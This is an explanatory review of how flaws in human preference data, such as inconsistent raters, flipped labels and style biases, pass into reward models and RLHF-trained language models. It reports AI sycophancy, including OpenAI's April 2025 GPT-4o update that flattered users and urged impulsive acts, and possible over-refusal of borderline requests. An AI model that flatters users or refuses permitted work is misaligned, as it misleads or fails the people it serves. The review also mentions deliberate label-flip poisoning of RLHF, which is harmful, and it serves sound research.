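| Measurement artefact | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen raters |
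| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | Use it in training |

A rater who gave the same greeting both 10 and 100 probably had no stable view of it, although PRISM's participants often saw several responses at once, so a plain greeting might have scored badly beside a warmer one. The categories are also the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had partly defined a non-attitude as an inconsistency on content that gives no plausible basis for a preference. Because they picked these 44 cases for being inconsistent, the table can't show how often raters contradict themselves.

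The paper also claims that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure seems to come from a much wider search, described in the appendix, which found nearly 44,000 pairs and a 55% inconsistency rate. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four responses to one prompt, enough for about 48,000 pairs. Much of that 55% may therefore be people giving different scores to different answers to the same prompt, as the project asked them to do.

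### The same request, worded differently

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has no repeated items. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected prompts mostly from the middle of that range, where they expected people to disagree.

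Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this set. They judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request about manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The reactor pair and one about computer security produced most of the large differences. Only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

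In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In 7.9% of cases, raters scored the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which prompts were worse, so other people might classify them differently.

The two kinds of error add up to 11.6% of the 673 comparisons. The paper gives more prominence to a figure of 35.7%, which counts every difference of 15 points or more, even where the prompts differed in harm. By the appendix's definitions, in 106 of those 240 "inconsistent" comparisons the rater had correctly given the worse prompt a higher score.

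### Does inconsistency change the verdict?

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. Both numbers depend on a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of the same rater's scores in random sets of prompts

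The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as child harm, with how much they vary across equally large sets of unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One question about children might be how schools vet their staff, and another how to win a child's trust online. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about children and 10 to every prompt about money would have a ratio of zero and look perfectly consistent. A rater who reads each prompt closely, and gives 5 to the question about schools and 95 to the one about winning trust, could have a ratio near 1. The ratio may therefore measure how much raters judge by topic, and a high value could be a sign of careful reading.

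The headline numbers also don't match the details in the appendix. The researchers divided the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is the only apparent source of the published 18.6%. The headline 13 points are the gap between the two halves' mean ratings. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

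The half of raters with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful, so the two halves differ by more than random error. If the other half were answering without thinking, their labels would make a safety dataset too permissive. But the evidence that they were is weak, because the ratio doesn't distinguish unthinking raters from discerning ones.

### Weak signals and minority views

An inconsistent rater can still provide useful information. If someone chooses A over B three times out of four, they have a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such labels can be reasonable. They object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some choices reflect no preference and others depend on the wording or order of the options. If people without a preference all pick the first response, or the one with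 bullet points, the labels are systematically biased, not just randomly noisy.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that better statistical models of noise exist, but they think the four kinds of response need different treatment, and a noise model would not distinguish them. They argue that inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistencies, which persist among raters who pass attention checks. They also think testing for inconsistency is affordable, since repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 job of 10,000 labels would add $250. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across feedback datasets, or whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

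A more serious worry is that filtering could silence people with unusual views. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some social groups, and warns that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or a real difference in values. Li and colleagues also treat disagreement as information. In their data, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

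Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether background predicts the inconsistency ratio, though they don't answer this objection directly. Age, race, education, politics and the other traits they examined explained almost none of the variation, so removing people with high ratios would probably not exclude any one demographic group. But it would exclude people who see less harm in borderline requests. If those people are the ones who distinguish a question about a danger from a request to cause it, a model trained on the remaining labels would be more likely to refuse both.

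## How do flaws in the data pass into the trained model?

Wrong labels in a large dataset may have almost no effect on the finished model, or they may reverse its behaviour on one kind of request, depending largely on which examples are mislabelled.

Suppose that for every prompt in a dataset, 80% of raters choose the better response. The reward model then learns a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, between the two responses. If 5% of the labels flip at random, 77% still favor the better response (0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20%). The gap shrinks to 1.21, but the reward model still ranks every pair the same way.

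Now suppose the same number of flips all fall on requests for medical advice, which make up 5% of the dataset. The gap everywhere else stays at 1.39. On medical advice, the better response wins only 20% of the time, so the gap becomes −1.39 and the reward model scores the worse response higher by the same margin. An overall accuracy score would show little of this damage, because the reward model still ranks 95% of pairs correctly.

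People can also flip labels on purpose, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites experiments in which this misled RLHF.

### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Nobody knows the true labels for human preference data, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, created their own. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as correct. A much smaller model generated pairs of summaries or chat replies, and the large model labelled them. The researchers corrupted a share of those labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and measured how often its responses outscored those it had given before this training.

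When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each extra ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons when 45% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

Randomly flipping labels moves every preference towards an even split, but reverses it only if more than half the labels are flipped. If a response should win 80% of the time, flipping 20% of labels leaves it winning 68% of the time, and flipping 40% leaves it winning 56%.

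Gao and colleagues tested two other kinds of noise, both of which produced more errors on pairs whose responses were similar in quality. They concluded that the amount of noise matters more than the type. But none of their three types favours a particular feature, such as length or flattery, so this conclusion doesn't extend to systematic label bias.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data and in TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries. To test DPO, they compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. To test reward models, they had the starting model write 20 responses and compared the one the reward model scored highest with the starting model's default response. GPT-5 judged each comparison, and the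 table shows how often the trained model's response or the highest-scoring response won.

| Method | Model | Data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model | Qwen 3 1.7B | Anthropic | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model | Qwen 3 1.7B | TL;DR | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |
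| DPO | Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO | Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO | Qwen 3 1.7B | Anthropic | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO | Qwen 3 1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

In every row, the second round of flips did more damage than the first. The column headings also understate the noise, because the original labels already contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would leave 45% wrong. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own noise-resistant method, so they had a reason to make the standard methods look weak, although they report tuning the settings of each method they compared.

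Both papers put the share of noisy labels in real preference data at 20 to 40%. Gao and colleagues took this range from studies that count any disagreement with a reference judgement as noise, so it probably includes differences in taste as well as mistakes.

Tolerance for flipped labels also varies between datasets. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied a simplified version of preference training that stops after a limited number of steps. They proved that a model can rank new pairs almost perfectly despite random flips if the dataset is large and the two kinds of example it must separate are clearly distinct. As the dataset grows, the share of flipped labels the model can tolerate approaches one half. If the two kinds overlap, the model needs far more data. The proof covers choices between single words or word fragments, so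 it is only a rough guide to full responses.

Clear differences between chosen and rejected responses may offer less protection when labeling errors depend on the content of a pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated such flipped labels, and accuracy fell more sharply on a version of Anthropic's data where these differences were large than on UltraFeedback. However, accuracy on the Anthropic data started much higher, so it had more room to fall.

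DPO seems especially sensitive to wrong labels. It did badly in that experiment and again in *CompassDPO* (2026), which randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a PKU-SafeRLHF training set. This is probably because DPO makes large updates when a label contradicts the model's current ranking.

### What did a reward model learn from HH-RLHF?

Artificial flips can't show which habits a model picks up from real labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) studied this using two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model was trained on three datasets and the later one on those three plus Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so comparing them gives an idea of what HH-RLHF added.

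The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo mark every conversation in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are "target features", meaning values the data was supposed to teach. The other 17 are "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive tone, which a model might learn by accident. A regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the reward model's score:

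score = baseline for the prompt + w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is the feature's "imprint", or how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same. Both responses in a pair follow the same conversation, and the baseline accounts for this.

Harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the earlier model but 2.09 points higher in the later one, on a scale running from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF seems to have made the reward model give higher scores to harmless text and depend less on eloquence, which it still rewarded.

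The later model gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of pairs, a result Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". In 8% of pairs, the earlier model had scored the rater's chosen response higher, but the later model did not.

Some of this resistance may be desirable. Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its raters, so a reward model that matched every label would have learned the raters' mistakes too. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements give some support to this reading. When it found a difference between the two responses, it agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also agreed with the rater, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed. Some of those disputed labels are probably wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share a bias, since all of them are built from language models. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of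 pairs, which suggests that many of the choices were close.

To test the effect of style alone, the researchers had another model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. After the rewording, the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive a response sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the rejected one rose by 12 to 13%. The effect is small, but it shows that a positive tone can affect a response's score even when the meaning is the same.

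These results come from one small reward model, and the researchers found that other language models sometimes assigned the features differently. The line between target and spoiler features is also a matter of judgement. Refusal is among the 17 spoilers, yet the paper describes the ability to refuse as desirable. A single weight for refusal combines sensible caution with the identity-based refusals that other researchers found in models trained on this dataset.

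### How does training enlarge a small lean?

RLHF can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong habit in the language model. The RLHF objective has a known ideal solution:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model, so the scores change it more.

Suppose raters prefer responses that open with a compliment by 60 to 40, and the responses are otherwise equally good. A 60/40 split means a score gap of 0.41, as with the landlord pair. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an opening compliment by exp(0.405/0.1), which is about 58. If 10% of the old model's responses opened with a compliment, about 86% of the new model's would, even though 40% of raters preferred responses without one. With β at 1, the share would rise only to about 14%.

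Real training usually stops short of this optimum because developers run a limited number of steps and a model can't adjust the probability of each response separately. The 86% therefore illustrates the strength of the objective's effect, and a real model would probably change less.

The same formula helps explain why random noise often does little harm. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the better response by about a million, and a gap of 1.21 multiplies them by about 177,000, so the ideal model almost always gives the better response in both cases. But for the medical prompts, where the gap is −1.39, training divides the odds of the better response by about a million.

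*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. For a given prompt, this happens exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher for responses that endorse the belief than for those that correct it. Comparing average scores is enough when training is gentle, but when it is aggressive, a few sycophantic responses with very high scores can outweigh a lower average. A model that almost never endorses the belief to begin with will change little, because it has little sycophancy to amplify.

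They then traced the difference in scores back to raters' choices between responses that endorse the belief and responses that correct it. A reward model that fits people's preferences exactly gives endorsements higher scores on average when the average log-odds of people choosing the endorsement are above zero. This average depends on how strong the preferences are, as well as on how many pairs favour endorsement. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, 60% of people prefer the endorsement, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The nine mild preferences contribute 9 × 0.41, or about 3.6, and the strong one contributes −4.6. The reward model would therefore give corrections higher scores on average, even though most people preferred the endorsement in nine of the ten pairs.

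To measure how often reward models favour false beliefs in practice, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The responses that accepted the mistake had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

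Researchers also generated several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model's bias can therefore help predict the direction in which optimisation will shift a model's behaviour.

This is good evidence that flaws pass from a reward model's scores to the trained model's behaviour. The evidence that they pass from labels to scores is weaker, because the experiment began with finished reward models and didn't vary the labels they had learned from. Some of their lean toward sycophancy could have come from the language models they were built on. The reward models also scored the correction higher than the sycophantic answer on most prompts, so these results don't suggest that RLHF always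 increases sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because a person who holds a misconception will tend to reward answers that agree with it. They did not test this. If they are right, the problem would affect HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena, whose raters judged answers to their own prompts.

### What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

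ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also let people rate answers to their own prompts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

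OpenAI published two explanations of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a more detailed and more cautious account. The update had combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

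Adding a signal could make a model more likely to flatter without any change to the existing labels. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 0.3 points below a frank one, while the thumbs ratings score it 0.4 points above. The flattering response is 0.1 points behind overall if the thumbs ratings count half as much as the main signal, and 0.1 points ahead if they count equally. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution would go from cutting the odds of flattery by nearly two thirds to almost tripling them.

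OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused. OpenAI had also seen users' saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases. The incident is still useful evidence because the company with the best access to the training data considered user feedback a likely contributor.

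The checks before launch did not stop the update. Its results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

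The user trial was a weak safeguard against flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which of two responses users prefer. If people tend to reward flattery, the tendency that made the model flattering in training will also help it do better in the trial. The expert testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the responses.

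OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when its measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to users' long-term satisfaction, and to let some users try updates early. The tests should make sycophancy easier to catch, but they run after training, so they don't prevent feedback from rewarding it.

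### What would better data not fix?

A reward model can learn the wrong rule from sensible labels, as with the penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment. Suppose raters choose the courteous message to the landlord in every pair, and the courteous messages all happen to include a date while the others don't. A rule that rewards dates would then fit the labels as well as a rule that rewards courtesy. A reward model that learned to reward dates would predict every label correctly, but it would also give "Pay up by Friday 3 May, you parasite" a high score because the message includes a date.

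Correcting labels can't solve this, because none of them are wrong. Adding courteous messages without dates and rude messages with dates would help with this coincidence. But nobody can anticipate every coincidence in a large dataset, and RLHF trains the language model on responses that raters never saw. In those responses, features that always appeared together in the data may appear separately.

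The model that a reward model is built on also influences its scores. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love".

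An earlier study by some of the same researchers found such a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found a matching difference in the original Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training. They also trained their own reward models on identical data and describe the inherited difference as "surprisingly durable".

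One-word answers are an unusual test, and preferring love to freedom isn't an error. But the experiment shows that two teams could train on the same flawless dataset and end up with reward models that have different values. Preference data corrects a leaning inherited from the base model only to the extent that the data covers the subject. Most datasets contain few pairs in which raters choose between achievement and friendship, so the leaning can remain.

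Finally, the RLHF objective can distort preferences even when the reward model has learned them perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model passes on that model's biases and can exaggerate the majority's preference. In extreme cases, the minority's preference disappears, which the paper calls "preference collapse".

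The compliment example shows both effects. If 60% of people want a compliment, a model that reflected their preferences would give one 60% of the time. With β at 1, the ideal solution does this only if the old model gave compliments half the time. If the old model gave them 10% of the time, the new one gives them 14% of the time. With β at 0.1, a model that started out giving compliments half the time would end up giving them about 98% of the time. The labels and scores are accurate in all three cases, so a developer who wanted 60% would have to change how the model learns from them.

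## Which measures of feedback quality have been proposed, and what does each detect?

In 2024, Shen and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried to measure and compare preference datasets. Many developers believed that carefully curated data worked better, but published comparisons used only summary statistics such as length. Kappa and consistency tests measure how reliable raters are, and feature discovery identifies what they reward, but a developer choosing between two datasets also needs to know which will train the better model. Researchers have since proposed several measures that might help. Some score a whole dataset, while others score each preference pair so that a developer can look for bad ones.

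### Changing the data and retraining

Shen and colleagues proposed three measures of feedback quality: the gain from more data, the tolerance of flipped labels, and the similarity of the two responses in a pair. They studied HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a release of LMArena votes, and trained reward models on each, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

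One proposed measure is how much better reward models predict raters' choices, in pairs kept out of training, when they are trained on larger samples of a dataset. Accuracy rose most on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7% each time the sample doubled, depending on the model. Reward models needed at least half of that dataset to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF.

If accuracy stops rising as pairs are added, the extra pairs are probably repeating what the model has already learned. This is useful to know before paying for more labels, and Shen and colleagues recommend that dataset makers report how much the full dataset adds over 10 to 25% of it. But it is a poor test of whether the labels are right. If raters always chose the longer response, a reward model could learn that rule from a small sample, and more data would add almost nothing. The held-out labels would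 have the same bias, so testing against them wouldn't reveal it.

Gains on held-out pairs also didn't carry over to RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. More data often made no difference to the RewardBench score and sometimes lowered it. The best dataset depended on the task. PKU-SafeRLHF did best on the safety questions at every dataset size, and 10,000 of its pairs gave a higher score than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback did best on chat and HH-RLHF on reasoning.

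To measure tolerance of flipped labels, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs and retrained the reward models. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages overstate the models' tolerance because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, for example, guessing would keep 71% of that peak, and a model that kept 78.9% would be right on only 55% of pairs.

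The result also depends on the base model. The figure of 78.9% comes from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, but its chat version kept 92.7% of its peak on the same dataset. Meta had already trained the chat version partly on HH-RLHF, which may explain the difference.

Accuracy stays fairly stable because random label flips usually make a reward model less confident without changing which response it scores higher. Shen and colleagues saw predicted probabilities drift towards 50% in all four datasets, fastest in HH-RLHF and LMArena. They suspect that HH-RLHF's labels were noisier to begin with.

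One proposed measure of feedback quality is how much noise, in the form of flipped labels, a dataset tolerates, on the grounds that better datasets tolerate more. This is plausible if the original errors are random, since a dataset that already contains many can absorb fewer new ones. But a dataset in which raters always chose the longer response would also tolerate flips very well, because every pair would show the same preference for length. High tolerance shows that the labels clearly favour some trait, which could be good or bad.

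### A score that improves as the data gets worse

Shen and colleagues also recommend reporting calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right. They sort predictions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

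A lower calibration error is better, and zero means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback had a calibration error on RewardBench of 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 when researchers deliberately flipped 30% of them, so its calibration improved even though the data got worse.

Training on noisy labels can lower a model's calibration error if the original model was overconfident. Suppose the original is 95% sure on average but right only 75% of the time, which gives an error of 0.20. After training on noisy labels, it might be 65% sure and right 72% of the time, for an error of 0.07. A model that always answers "50%" would have no calibration error, since each response in a pair is equally likely to come first, but it would be useless for training. Calibration error is therefore informative only alongside accuracy,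 and a developer who compared datasets on calibration alone could choose the one with more wrong labels.

### How different are the two responses?

The third measure from Shen and colleagues compares the two responses in each pair without using the labels. They turned each response into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. They expected dissimilar responses to be more informative, because a reward model can learn little from two nearly identical texts. HH-RLHF had many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, probably because related models had written both responses in each pair.

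To test whether this mattered, Shen and colleagues trained some reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, and others on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. They suggest that the embeddings were too crude for the larger models, or that the value of a pair depends on what the model has already learned.

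Similarity can also be a poor guide to which pairs matter. Suppose two replies about a medicine are identical except that one recommends 5 mg and the other 50 mg. Their embeddings would be very close, but the choice between them could be the most important in the dataset. By the same measure, a good answer paired with a string of random symbols would count as highly informative, although almost any model could already tell them apart.

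### Accuracy as a measure of data

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can also serve as a measure by itself. It requires only the dataset and a model trained on most of it, and guessing would score 50%. A high score means that raters' choices follow a pattern the model can learn. A low score may mean that raters were careless, the choices were difficult, or raters had different values. Scores from two datasets are hard to compare because one may contain easier pairs, such as good answers paired with gibberish.

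A benchmark makes reward models comparable by giving them all the same questions. Malik and colleagues used RewardBench 2 to compare reward models trained on two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork. Skywork's data worked better for safety and staying on topic, and Tulu's for factuality. Training on both gave the highest average score with every base model. But for maths, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat those built on Llama models ten times larger, so a high maths score is weak evidence that the preference data was good.

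Benchmark scores are useful for choosing data only if they predict how the finished language model will perform. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the first RewardBench no longer predicted this performance for the top reward models, as those with higher scores tended to produce worse results in RLHF. Malik and colleagues saw signs that developers had been optimising for that benchmark, which could help explain the mismatch.

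RewardBench 2 scores predict well how reward models perform in one use, best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt. The models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions.

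The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of RLHF. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to train a language model that had averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version trained with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced language models about as good as the DPO version, provided the reward models suited the training setup.

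The reward model's suitability for the particular RLHF setup mattered more. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even within one family. This happened, for example, when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu model, also built on Llama. Results also fell when the reward model's preference data covered different prompts from those used in RLHF. A reward model trained only on Skywork's data did badly when RLHF used Tulu's prompts. The same dataset could therefore look good or bad depending on the prompts a developer plans to use. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks and concluded that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

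Later evidence gives developers more reason for caution. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict the preferences of individual users. It also measures how closely three benchmarks' rankings of reward models match the models' performance in use, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The paper's own benchmark did best, with correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for RLHF. Its versions of Chatbot Arena and PRISM scored between 0.03 and 0.14. All six published correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the paper ranked only six reward models. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.37.

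### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can have very different effects on training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Their scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The paper then used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The reward rose steadily both times, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

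Lai and colleagues measure spurious correctness, the share of a reward model's correct choices whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. In one of their examples, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation, and the better response is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list. A reward model that chooses it because of the bullets is right for the wrong reason. On three benchmarks, the rates were 59.0%, 36.7% and 62.4% for RRM-32B, compared with 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B.

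This measure found a difference that accuracy missed, but the comparison of training outcomes involved only two reward models. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same series as the model it helped train, which may have contributed to its success. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates of spurious correctness, which isn't surprising because it also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. A model's stated reasons may differ from what determined its choice. The method can't be used on ordinary reward models because they produce only a score.

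### Training the same model on different datasets

Developers can train language models directly on each dataset and test the resulting models, which avoids relying on a reward model's accuracy. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this with five public datasets, using DPO with the same settings each time. The table shows the average score on 14 tests for two of the models.

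| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

The top three datasets ranked in the same order for both models, but the bottom two swapped places. The average also hides strengths on particular tasks. Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best results on both coding tests for both models, even though it came last overall for Llama.

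This is the most direct way to find out what a dataset does, but the 14 tests cover only knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, maths and coding. None is designed to detect toxicity, social bias or over-refusal, so a dataset that taught a model to insult people could rank first if it also improved the model's maths.

Djuhera and colleagues also looked for suspicious labels by scoring every pair with an independent reward model and counting how often the chosen response scored higher. The chosen response scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The share was larger in the coding dataset, where errors may be easier to spot. A second reward model gave similar results.

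The other 20 to 30% of labels aren't necessarily wrong, since the responses may be almost equally good or the reward model may be mistaken. The reward model learned from other preference datasets, so this measure partly shows how closely a new dataset resembles older ones. If raters across all these datasets favoured assertive writing, the reward model would probably agree with their mistaken labels.

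Automatic judges can also rank the same responses differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses reward model scores as its standard of quality, though it acknowledges that they are imperfect estimates of human preferences. A reward model and a language model acting as judge gave different rankings of responses to 10,000 prompts from a version of UltraFeedback. DPO worked better on the data selected by the reward model. That supports using the reward model in this case, but the researchers had to train on both selections to learn which judge had chosen better data.

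### Which pairs push the model in the wrong direction?

A score for a whole dataset doesn't show which labels a developer should check. One simple way to score individual pairs is to take a model already trained with DPO and calculate the reward that DPO's formula implies for each response. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between its two rewards, and trains new models on only 10% of the data. But a pair can be difficult because both responses are good or because the label is wrong, and the gap alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

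Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much a single pair helps or harms a reward model. The developer needs a trained reward model, its training data, and a small validation set of pairs whose labels they trust. The method then estimates how the loss on the trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the pair's loss)

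A gradient lists how a loss changes with each model parameter. Training on a pair moves the parameters in the direction that lowers that pair's loss. H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters, which determines how far the parameters would move. If the move also lowers the loss on the trusted pairs, the influence is negative and the pair is helpful. If it raises that loss, the influence is positive and the pair is suspect.

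Suppose the trusted pairs all favour a short, accurate reply over a rambling one. A training pair in which the rater chose a rambling reply would push the reward model towards longer text and worsen its predictions on the trusted pairs. The method would flag that pair without retraining the model.

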